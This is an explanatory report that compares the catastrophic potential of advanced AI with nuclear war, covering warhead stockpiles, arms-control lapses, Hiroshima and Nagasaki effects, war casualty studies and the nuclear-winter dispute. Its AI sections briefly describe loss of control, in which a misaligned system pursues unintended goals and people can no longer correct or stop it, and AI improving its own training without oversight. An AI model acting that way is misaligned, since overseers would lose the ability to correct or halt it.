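# Comparing the catastrophic potential of advanced AI with nuclear war

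## What is compared, and how the evidence differs

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence both appear on lists of things that could kill much or all of humanity. Nuclear weapons have been on such lists since the early Cold War. AI was added more recently, and in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Comparing the two is awkward because nuclear war is a type of event, fought with weapons that have already destroyed two cities, while AI is a technology in daily use whose worst feared effects have never happened.

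### Severity, probability and knowledge

The claim that AI is "as dangerous as nuclear war" may be about severity (how many people the worst case would kill) or probability (how likely that case is within a stated period). How much anyone knows about either is a separate question. The term "catastrophic potential" covers all three, so people discussing severity can easily talk past people discussing probability.

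A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive, the threshold used in a large 2022 forecasting tournament. With a little over eight billion people alive, that is more than 800 million deaths. By comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population. Extinction is the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Forecasters and philosophers set the threshold for extinction differently, and some count a few thousand survivors as extinction, so any figure for extinction should be given with its threshold.

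Analysts combine severity with probability by calculating expected deaths, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. This can change which hazard ranks as worse. In an invented example, hazard A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this century and would kill all eight billion people, while hazard B has a 1 in 100 chance and would kill one billion. A is eight times as bad if they are ranked by worst case. But B has 10 million expected deaths to A's 800,000, which makes it more than twelve times as bad by that measure.

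Suppose that nobody knows A's probability well. Half the specialists say 1 in 100, and the other half say 1 in a million. Someone who trusts both camps equally would average the two estimates to get about 1 in 200, which raises A's expected deaths to 40 million, four times B's. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 1 in 100 estimate. The order has reversed again, even though only opinion about A has changed.

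People object to expected deaths as a measure for opposite reasons. Some philosophers think it understates how bad extinction would be, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Others distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny, guessed probability by an enormous number. Both objections apply more strongly to AI than to nuclear war, because the case against AI relies more on extinction and the estimates rely more on guesswork.

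### Observed, modelled, judged

The best evidence of what nuclear weapons can do comes from observation. On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and investigators have since mapped the burnt area, estimated the number of dead and followed the survivors for decades. They still disagree about how many people died, but no one disputes that one bomb can destroy the centre of a city.

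The evidence for nuclear winter is less direct. Nuclear winter is global cooling caused by soot from burning cities that reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and blocks sunlight. No one has seen it happen, so the case for it comes from models built on known physics. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, sets out the chain of causes. Detonations start fires. With enough fuel and favourable air conditions, separate fires merge into a firestorm, whose rising column carries soot upward. If the soot stops in the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove it fairly quickly. If it reaches the stratosphere, it can stay for years. The land then cools, crops suffer, and food markets and governments respond. Modellers summarise the middle of this chain in one number, the soot injection, which is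 the mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, measured in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

Uncertainty accumulates with each link in the chain. The committee found that researchers have poor data on the combustible material in modern cities, do not understand well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, and cannot say with confidence how much soot rain would wash out. The first and last links depend on human decisions about how many warheads to fire and how trading nations respond to a shortage. Many older studies assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles contain, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, though the committee thinks about half is more likely. The committee ran no models of its own and its remit excluded radioactive fallout, so its review is more useful for identifying weaknesses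 in the models than for estimating how many people would die.

The claim that AI could cause human extinction rests on judgement, in the form of arguments or of forecasts by specialists and superforecasters (people whose past predictions in scored contests were unusually accurate). There is no past case to draw on. Researchers can use physics to estimate the effects of soot from a nuclear war, but nobody can use it to work out what a system more capable than people would do.

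In the essay *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the Canadian engineer Makrehchi (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because some failures of either could be irreversible and worldwide. But he also argues that societies adapted after being shaken by writing, the printing press, the Black Death and nuclear weapons. He concludes that AI is governable in its typical effects and possibly not in its extreme ones. The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because if a civilization had not survived an upheaval, no one would be left to record it. Any living historian would therefore find a record of survival, whatever the odds had been.

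Makrehchi also proposes tests that could make the question depend more on observation and less on argument. One is whether AI systems begin to materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether harm from AI grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it. A clear result on either test would not prove that extinction is coming, but it would be more useful than another analogy.

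The grades "observed" and "judged" apply to particular claims, not to nuclear war or AI as a whole. The effects of a single nuclear bomb have been observed, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so any figure for the chance of a US–Russian one is a judgement. Some harms from AI have also been observed, all far smaller than a catastrophe. Weak evidence for a danger leaves a wide range of defensible estimates, both high and low, so it doesn't show that the danger is small.

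### Nuclear weapons and their owners

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that takes its energy from atomic nuclei. In a fission weapon, heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium split in a chain reaction. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei, which can release much more energy. A weapon's yield is the mass of TNT that would release the same energy, which was about 15,000 tonnes for the Hiroshima bomb. The energy comes out as heat, a shock wave and radiation. The National Academies note that the heat can burn people and set materials alight kilometres away. An explosion at or near the ground also throws up debris that returns as radioactive fallout. Direct deaths are those from blast, heat, fire and radiation, and exclude deaths from a later famine.

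Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), a French-language table of the same count, gives the breakdown by country.

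| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

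Russia and the United States own almost 86% of the world's nuclear warheads. The total is still falling, but only because the two countries are taking apart old warheads. The number of usable warheads grew by roughly 130 in a year.

All these numbers are estimates, because governments keep the real ones secret. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, publishes the same total as SIPRI, but this isn't an independent check because the same people do much of the counting. On its site, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give 3,912 deployed warheads, which was SIPRI's figure for the year before. A better check is the March 2026 testimony to Congress by the head of US Strategic Command, who put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than SIPRI's estimate. An error of that size hardly matters for a comparison of catastrophes, which depends far more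 on how many warheads would be fired. The National Academies suggest that modellers study wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation.

### What remains of the limits

For fifteen years, the New START treaty capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 with the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the central limits informally, but the United States did not reply. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’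 Treaty*, reports that this left no legally binding limit on either country's deployment of strategic weapons. The expiry also ended the treaty declarations that outside analysts had relied on for official data.

Russia says it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the two countries still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including notifying each other before certain missile launches and each running a round-the-clock centre for urgent messages. Both also remain bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits them to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race.

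In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control, Daryl Kimball points out that the same countries have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, and that no negotiations are under way. Lewis (2026) is less pessimistic in *The 700 Club*, and proposes that the three countries each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On the latest figures he can find, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, so none of them would have to make cuts, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite, without inspectors. He admits that the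 pledge would not limit the number of warheads.

### Advanced AI, malicious use and loss of control

Advanced AI here means the most capable AI systems of late 2026 and anything beyond them, including hypothetical systems that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Most arguments about extinction concern systems that do not exist and so cannot be tested. Researchers can test existing systems, but applying their findings to later ones requires further argument.

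An AI system of this kind is software. Its developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Makrehchi considers this the main difference from nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. The contrast is weaker for building AI systems than for copying them, because training the most capable ones takes huge data centres. Makrehchi also expects production to stay concentrated while use spreads.

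Advanced AI might contribute to mass death in two broad ways. The first is malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by automating cyberattacks or designing a new pathogen. How much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it is an open question. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This could cause harm even if nobody intends it. The cause researchers mostly fear is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

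If operators can switch off a misaligned system, they have a faulty product but have not lost control of it. Loss of control would become a catastrophe only if the system also had the means to kill people on a large scale and acted in a way that did so. Misuse and loss of control can also combine, if someone deliberately releases a system that nobody can then recall.

The distinction between malicious use and loss of control affects which remedies would work. Treating AI like a weapon means applying the kinds of controls that states apply to nuclear weapons: inspection, licensing, bans on possession, deterrence, and enforcement by force. Keeping a dangerous system from terrorists would help against malicious use, but it would not prevent a licensed, well-meaning owner from losing control of the system.

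### An event and a technology

Nuclear war is an event that starts on a particular day, while AI is a technology with many uses. AI might cause harm through a pathogen, a cyberattack, a system that people can no longer correct, or a war started by a machine's error. Comparing "the risk of nuclear war" with "the risk from AI" therefore compares unlike things, which distorts the numbers in several ways.

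A nuclear war need not be a global catastrophe. The smallest of the National Academies' scenarios is a single explosion. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the chance of some nuclear war this century were 20%, and that one such war in ten would kill a tenth of humanity. The nuclear figure to compare with an AI estimate would then be 2%, provided the AI estimate also referred to the death of a tenth of humanity this century. An AI estimate also depends on which routes to catastrophe the estimator has included. A nuclear war that an AI system helped to start is both a nuclear risk and an AI risk, so adding the two risks together would count it twice.

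The technologies also differ in what people would give up by restraining them. Nuclear technology provides electricity and medical treatments, but a state can forgo warheads and keep both. The beneficial and dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate because, as Makrehchi points out, a model that helps design drugs may also help someone make a pathogen.

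## Deaths from blast, fire and fallout in Hiroshima, Nagasaki and a US–Russian war

The United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. It bombed Hiroshima at 8:15 a.m. on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki at 11:02 a.m. on 9 August (Kimball, 2020, *The Hiroshima and Nagasaki Bombings and the Nuclear Danger Today*). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons (15,000 tonnes of TNT). The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of 21 kilotons and hit a city of about 260,000 people (Arms Control Today, 2020).

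### What the two bombs did

According to figures used by the National Academies, a nuclear weapon that explodes in the lower atmosphere releases about 35% of its energy as heat and light, 50% as blast and 15% as nuclear radiation. The heat arrives before the blast because it travels at almost the speed of light. A 20-kiloton weapon gives off most of its heat in under two seconds. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, includes a photograph of a patient whose burns match the dark parts of a kimono, which absorbed more heat than the light parts.

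The blast wave that follows seldom kills people through pressure alone. A human body can withstand about 30 pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure, while a typical house collapses at around 5 psi. Most people killed by a blast die because a building falls on them or the wind throws them against something.

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites thin materials such as paper and fabric, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and electrical equipment. The National Academies cite an estimate that blast damage started more than half of the fires in Hiroshima. The blast also wrecked the city's fire stations. The fires merged into a firestorm and burned about 11.4 square kilometres, four times the area that burned in Nagasaki. Blast and fire damaged or destroyed 92% of the buildings within Hiroshima's city limits, compared with 36% in Nagasaki, although the Nagasaki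 bomb was more powerful. Researchers usually attribute the difference to terrain, building density and weather.

Radiation harms people at the moment of the explosion and later. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a dose of 450 rem (a unit of biological damage from radiation) within a short time gives half of those exposed a fatal illness, which can take weeks to kill them. A dose of 50 rem usually causes no immediate symptoms, but between 0.4% and 2.5% of a large population exposed to it would later die of cancer. Radiation from the explosion itself can kill at a greater range than blast or heat if the weapon is small, but not if it is large.

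Most of the radiation deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably came from the explosions themselves, although Kimball writes that "deadly fallout" followed the two bombings. Both bombs exploded too high for heavy fallout. Photographs of the clouds show a gap between the white cap, which held the radioactive remains of the bomb, and the dark stem of dust from the ground, which suggests that little of the dust became radioactive.

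### Why the death tolls differ by a factor of two

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A statement on the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020), the US military first estimated 70,000 immediate deaths in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki, a total of 110,000. Later independent estimates were 140,000 and 70,000, a total of 210,000. The Bulletin attributes the uncertainty to the scale of the damage and the disruption the war had already caused in Japan.

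Nobody could count every body, so any estimate of the deaths depends on how many people were in each city on the morning it was bombed. A register of residents would omit soldiers, conscripted workers and people who had come in for the day. The estimate also depends on the cut-off date. Someone who received a fatal dose of radiation in Hiroshima on 6 August might still have been alive at the end of the month, and an estimate of immediate deaths would leave that person out. It is hard to say how much of the gap between estimates comes from the cut-off date and how much from the population figures.

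The gap between the low and high estimates matters less than it seems when comparing the bombings with other catastrophes. One bomb killed about 15% of the people in Nagasaki on the low estimate and about 27% on the high one. A weaker bomb killed roughly twice as many people in Hiroshima, so yield alone doesn't predict deaths well.

### From 15 to 300 kilotons

According to Arms Control Today's *Plan A* (2020), a typical modern deployed warhead has about ten times the yield of the 1945 bombs, and some have much more.

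A blast wave expands through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. Producing the same pressure twice as far away therefore takes eight times the energy. In other words, the distance *r* at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield *W*, provided that the height of the explosion increases in the same proportion:

*r*₂ = *r*₁ × (*W*₂ / *W*₁)^(1/3)

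The area inside that distance grows with the two-thirds power of the yield.

Some studies estimate deaths by counting the people who live inside the 5 psi ring, assuming that the number of survivors inside it roughly equals the number of deaths outside. For a one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) weapon exploding at 2,400 metres, the Office of Technology Assessment gave the ring a radius of 7 kilometres. Scaling this down gives a radius of about 1.7 kilometres for 15 kilotons and 4.7 kilometres for 300. This twentyfold increase in yield multiplies the radius by 2.7 and the area by 7.4, from about 9 square kilometres to 69.

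Twenty 15-kiloton weapons would cover nearly three times the area of a single 300-kiloton weapon with the same total energy, if their rings did not overlap. By the same rule, ten 40-kiloton warheads would cover slightly more ground than one megaton weapon, despite having only 40% of its energy. An arsenal's total megatonnage is therefore a poor measure of how much of a city it could destroy.

Heat reaches further than this rule implies. Ignoring absorption by the air, it weakens roughly with the square of distance, so the area at risk of fire grows faster with yield than the area of blast damage. The National Academies calculate that in clear air a 20-kiloton weapon could ignite modern urban materials over about 13 square kilometres, and a one-megaton weapon over 326. On that trend, going from 15 to 300 kilotons would enlarge the area at risk about twelve times. But buildings block some of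 the heat, and including them in a simulation of a 10-kiloton explosion in San Francisco considerably shrank the area that received enough heat to start fires.

Measurements from American atmospheric tests in the 1950s support the blast rule well, though it assumes flat ground. Estimating deaths from damage is less certain, because no 300-kiloton weapon has ever exploded over a city. Deaths may also rise by less than a factor of 7.4, because the outer parts of a city are usually less densely populated than the centre.

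### The 1979 study

The Office of Technology Assessment's study grew out of a dispute about limited nuclear war. According to Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had asked the office four years earlier to check the Pentagon's surprisingly low casualty estimates. The office found that the estimates rested on unreasonable assumptions, and the committee then asked for a fuller assessment.

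The office first considered attacks on a single city, either Detroit or Leningrad. Its estimates of the dead ranged from 220,000 to 2.5 million, depending on the weapons and conditions. It then considered three larger types of attack, each by the Soviet Union on the United States and by the United States on the Soviet Union.

| Targets | Weapons | American deaths | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
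| Oil refineries | 10 missiles, each with several warheads | About 5 million | About 1 million |
| Missile silos, bomber bases and missile-submarine bases | Varied between studies | 1 million to 20 million | 1 million to more than 10 million |
| Military and economic targets, including many in cities | Thousands of warheads in the Soviet attack, most of a megaton or more; smaller ones in much of the American reply | 70 million to 160 million | 50 million to 100 million |

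For the two largest attacks, the office compared existing government studies instead of running its own model. The results differ mainly because the studies made different assumptions about shelter and the height of the explosions. A 1977 Pentagon study put American deaths in the all-out attack at 155 to 165 million if every weapon exploded at ground level and people took no protective measures. Another agency estimated 122 million deaths, assuming that half the weapons exploded in the air. Its estimate fell to 100 million with people in existing shelters, and to 20 million with the cities evacuated beforehand. The last figure assumes that tens of millions of people would leave in time and find protection from fallout where they went, which would be hard for any government to achieve.

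All these totals cover deaths from blast and radiation in the first 30 days. Military planners left out deaths from fire because fire depends too much on weather and construction to predict. The totals also omit people who would die later of their injuries, or of cold and hunger the following winter. The office expected those causes to kill millions more, perhaps tens of millions, and separately estimated that radiation would cause millions of cancer deaths over 40 years.

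The omissions matter more in a large war than in an attack on one city. At the time, American hospitals could treat 1,000 to 2,000 severe burn cases, while a single weapon could cause more than 10,000. One ruined city could get help from the rest of the country, but the office doubted that much help would come from anywhere if an attack damaged 250 cities. Researchers cannot infer such a nationwide breakdown from Hiroshima, and models that add up the damage from separate explosions omit it.

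### Aiming at cities or at forces

Military planners distinguish counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's forces, from countervalue attacks, which target its cities and industry. The choice between them affects how many people die and what kills them.

Factories and houses are fragile, so an explosion high in the air destroys them over the largest area. Such an explosion produces little local fallout, and most victims die from blast or fire close to the target. Missile silos are built to withstand attack, and destroying them generally takes an explosion at or near the ground. Many silos are far from cities, so the blast kills relatively few civilians, but the wind can carry the fallout to cities. In the office's example, fallout from a one-megaton ground explosion in Detroit could cause acute radiation sickness in Cleveland if the wind blew from the north-west.

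The death toll from an attack on military forces therefore depends heavily on the weapons used. The government studies estimated that an attack on American missile silos alone would kill about 1% of the population if two 550-kiloton weapons exploded in the air over each silo, and about 10% if two three-megaton weapons exploded on the ground at each one. More accurate missiles have since allowed countries to use smaller warheads, which should reduce deaths among people living near a target.

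The distinction between attacking military targets and attacking people blurs when a military target is in a city. The Cipher Brief's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb* quotes a 1945 American planning document that called Hiroshima "an important depot and port of embarkation" in an urban industrial area. In the 1979 study, deliberately targeting people as part of the all-out attack added only 20 to 30 million deaths on each side, because strikes on industry and bases would already have hit many cities.

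A modern attack on military forces could still kill many civilians. In the National Academies' scenario for a US–Russian war, only 400 of the 2,000 warheads explode in or near urban areas, but 1,080 explode at low altitude or on the ground, where they would produce the most fallout. Because the committee left out fallout, its scenario would give too low a figure for direct deaths, though it is a reasonable starting point for studying soot and cooling.

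### Plan A

*Plan A*, a four-minute video from Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, presents a more recent simulation of a war between the United States and Russia. The war starts in Europe with tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. It then escalates to long-range strategic weapons and finally to attacks on cities. The simulation used independent assessments of each country's deployed weapons, war plans and likely targets. Its casualty estimates come from NUKEMAP, an online tool that Alex Wellerstein developed at the Stevens Institute of Technology.

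The simulated war kills 34.1 million people and injures 57.4 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario*. The Independent reports that these casualties occur in the first hours. They exclude deaths from fallout, the collapse of medical care and any later cooling of the climate. Arms Control Today does not list how many warheads each side fires in each phase, so it is hard to tell how much of the toll comes from the attacks on cities.

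Plan A's death toll is far lower than that of the all-out war in the 1979 study, partly because American and Russian stockpiles have shrunk by about 90% since the Cold War and their warheads have become smaller. Plan A also counts only deaths in the first few hours and excludes fallout, whereas the older studies counted fallout deaths for 30 days, so the lower toll does not mean that nuclear war has become mild.

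Some criticism of Plan A concerns how likely such a war is. In *US-Russia nuclear war would kill 34 million people within hours* (2019), Sam Dudin, a research fellow at the British defence institute RUSI, calls the scenario unlikely because both countries want to avoid even a conventional war with each other. Alexander Glaser, one of the researchers behind Plan A, told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that the simulation is not meant as a forecast. Neither point affects the estimate of deaths if the war took place, which depends on the choice of targets and on how accurately NUKEMAP estimates the deaths from each explosion.

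Plan A's 34 million deaths are about 0.4% of the people alive today. The highest estimates in the 1979 study, which include deliberate attacks on people, total about 320 million for the two countries, or roughly 7% of the world's population at the time. Each total leaves out deaths in allied countries or later deaths, which could raise it substantially. Direct deaths in these simulations still stay below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. A US–Russian war would probably cross that threshold only if soot from the fires cut harvests in the rest of the world.

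## The dispute over nuclear winter after an India–Pakistan war

Scientists disagree about how much soot from burning cities would rise high enough to cool the planet. Much of the argument concerns a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities, which would be far smaller than a US–Russian war.

### From a burning city to a colder planet

The amount of soot that a burning city sends into the upper atmosphere is roughly the product of five quantities:

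*soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that escapes rain*

If all five inputs are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the soot estimate will be wrong by a factor of 32.

How long the soot lasts depends on how high it rises. In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, a comparison of the two main research groups, the retired atmospheric scientist Hess (2020) reports that the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan. It begins at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg, where wartime bombing started a firestorm, so smoke there has a shorter distance to climb.

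Three things can lift the soot. The heat of the fire carries it up first. Water vapour in the smoke may then condense into a storm cloud, releasing heat that pushes the smoke higher, though rain from the cloud may also remove some of the soot. Finally, the black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. Soot that starts a few kilometres below the stratosphere can reach it this way over days or weeks, if rain doesn't remove it first.

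Modellers measure how long soot lasts by its e-folding time, *τ*, which is the time its mass takes to fall to about 37% of the starting value. The mass *M* left after *t* years is:

*M*(*t*) = *M*(0) × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

With an e-folding time of 8.4 years, 30% of the soot is still there after a decade. With 4.2 years, only 9% is.

Each added layer of soot blocks less sunlight than the one above it. If one layer absorbs a fifth of the light, an identical layer beneath it absorbs a fifth of what remains. Once the soot has blocked most of the light, adding more makes little difference, which Journé (2023) calls saturation in a set of conference slides. Land cools quickly when the light fades, but the oceans cool and recover slowly, so the National Academies committee thinks some cooling could persist for decades after the soot has gone.

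### From TTAPS to the revival of 2007

The term "nuclear winter" dates from the early 1980s. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), a history of the debate for the Arms Control Association, cites a 1982 paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks on smoke after a nuclear war and a 1983 paper in *Science* by Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, known as TTAPS after their initials. These researchers expected a war between the superpowers to bring twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer.

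American and international agencies then paid for a series of larger studies. These softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still supported the view that a superpower war would cool the whole planet disastrously. The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller argued that too many uncertainties remained to know what a war would do to the climate, though he did not deny that cooling could happen.

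Early estimates of the soot from a nuclear war were very uncertain. In 1990 the TTAPS scientists estimated that a full nuclear war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would produce anywhere from 20 to 290 Tg (million tonnes). The end of the Cold War then made such a war seem less likely, and many scientists turned to other subjects for nearly two decades.

In 2007 several of the same people returned to the question, using better climate models and studying smaller wars. Toon and colleagues estimated the smoke from 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, which made up less than 0.03% of the explosive yield of the world's arsenals. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) calculated the smoke's effect on the climate in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. According to Journé, the calculation used 1 to 5 Tg of soot and gave a global cooling of 1.25°C after three years and 0.5°C after ten, with about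 10% less rain and snow.

That is much less cooling than studies in the 1980s predicted for a superpower war, but it lasts longer. Robock and colleagues explain that the older models did not properly represent how sunlight lifts smoke into the high stratosphere, where little removes it.

Writers use the term "nuclear winter" inconsistently when describing an India–Pakistan war. Ross writes that the early findings on regional wars did not amount to a nuclear winter as such, while Hess applies the term to later results for the same war. A claim that a simulation "produced no nuclear winter" is therefore hard to interpret without the simulated temperature change.

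### One hundred bombs, two answers

The Toon–Robock group later refined its calculation in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014), which used a model that included the oceans, sea ice and atmospheric chemistry. In the model, 5 Tg of soot had an e-folding time of 8.7 years in the stratosphere, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. Average surface temperatures fell to the lowest in a thousand years. The soot also heated the upper stratosphere by more than 80°C, which sped up the reactions that destroy ozone, and populated areas lost 20% to 50% of the ozone that protects them from ultraviolet light. Killing frosts shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days in years two to five.

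Mills and colleagues spread the soot through a layer between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up instead of simulating the fires. They took that height from simulations of the Hamburg firestorm and of a large Canadian forest fire in 2001. In their model, sunlight then lifted most of the soot into the stratosphere.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos tried to calculate how high the soot would rise instead of assuming it. They simulated the fireball, then the fire on the ground, and finally the climate. Their fires made 3.7 Tg of soot, not far short of the 5 Tg assumed in earlier studies, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, which they took as the top of the layer where weather occurs. The effect on global temperature was small and distinguishable from normal variation only in the first five years.

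The two groups used the same climate model. When the Los Alamos team gave it 5 Tg of soot at the height Mills and colleagues had chosen, it produced much the same cooling as earlier studies. The soot's e-folding time was 8.4 years in that run and 4.2 years when the team used their own soot estimate. So the dispute is almost entirely about what happens in the first hours after the explosion, as the smoke rises.

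| | Toon–Robock group | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Place simulated | Indian and Pakistani cities | A suburb of Atlanta, Georgia |
| Fuel per square metre | 126 to 945 kg in the top 50 targets | 1.4 kg in the 13 km² target area; 9.1 kg over the full 100 km² |
| Type of fire | Firestorm | Many fires merging, without a firestorm |
| Soot | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Starting height | Assumed, about 9 to 13.5 km | Calculated, mostly below 9 km |
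| Lift from condensing water | Included in simplified form | Left out |
| Loss to rain | 20% | 78% of the soot below 9 km, within two months |

The Toon–Robock group calculated the fuel figures for Atlanta. Los Alamos chose the suburb partly because it had good data on the buildings and plants there, and partly because, as a weapons laboratory, it was reluctant to name a foreign city as a target.

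Different estimates of how much fuel there is to burn explain much of the disagreement. The Toon–Robock group assumes that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, so 100 bombs burn 1,300. Producing 5 Tg of soot from that area requires nearly 4 kilograms of soot per square metre. If the area held 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre, more than 40% of the fuel's weight would have to turn to soot, but if it held 200 kilograms, only about 2% would.

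### The comment and the reply

Robock, Toon and Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos study in 2019. They objected mainly that Los Alamos had not simulated a firestorm, the kind of fire that burned Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden. An American military handbook gives rough conditions for a firestorm: a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings alight at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The Atlanta suburb used in the Los Alamos simulation had far less fuel than that. The critics also objected that the simulated air was dry and stable, which would hold the smoke down, and that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, although the wartime fires burned for hours.

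In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team agreed that its simulation had not produced a firestorm. It argued that one was unlikely in India or Pakistan because concrete buildings dominate the dense districts there. Concrete doesn't burn, and the blast would bring much of it down onto flammable material. The team also gave its wind speed as 2.4 metres per second, within the limit for a firestorm. It defended the short simulation by arguing that paper and other thin fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that can reach high altitudes. It accepted that the effect of condensing water needed more research, since the extra rain might remove more soot than the extra lift carried up.

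The team ran new simulations to test the effect of fuel load. Raising the load from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre roughly doubled the soot, but raising it to 720 kilograms, near the top of the Toon–Robock range, increased the soot only about sixfold. The team attributes this to very intense fires using up oxygen faster than fresh air can flow in. If this is right, estimates that scale soot in proportion to fuel are much too high for dense cities.

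The original study also assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot. Based on measurements of burning vegetation, the Los Alamos team thinks this overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. If its numbers are right, the sixfold increase for a dense city would give about 22 Tg of soot, but the correction would reduce that to between 0.2 and 2 Tg, below the 5 Tg in dispute.

That result depends on a fire model that its critics distrust, and on the assumption that a city burns like a forest. Soot forms when carbon burns with too little oxygen. An oxygen-starved fire may burn less fuel, as Los Alamos says, but it should also turn a larger share of that fuel into soot. Cities also contain plastics and other materials that forests don't.

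The Toon–Robock assumptions have weak points too. Only one of the two atomic bombs dropped on cities started a firestorm, and that was in Hiroshima, which was built mostly of wood. Toon and Robock estimate the fuel in Indian and Pakistani cities from population density and data for richer countries, which they cut by half. Hess recommends surveying the buildings themselves, including their cladding and insulation. Without such a survey, the estimate of 126 to 945 kilograms of fuel per square metre remains an informed guess, though it represents central Karachi better than an American suburb does.

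### A second weapons laboratory

Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore simulated the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They used a weather model to follow the smoke from individual fires and a separate climate model to simulate what the smoke did afterwards. They varied the fuel rather than assuming one type of city.

When each fire burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot never reached the stratosphere and the average global climate did not change. When there were 100 fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, each burning 160 kilograms per square metre, the soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. The news site ZME Science reports a drop in global temperature of 1 to 1.5°C, close to the 2007 result. But the soot affected sunlight for only about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in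 earlier work.

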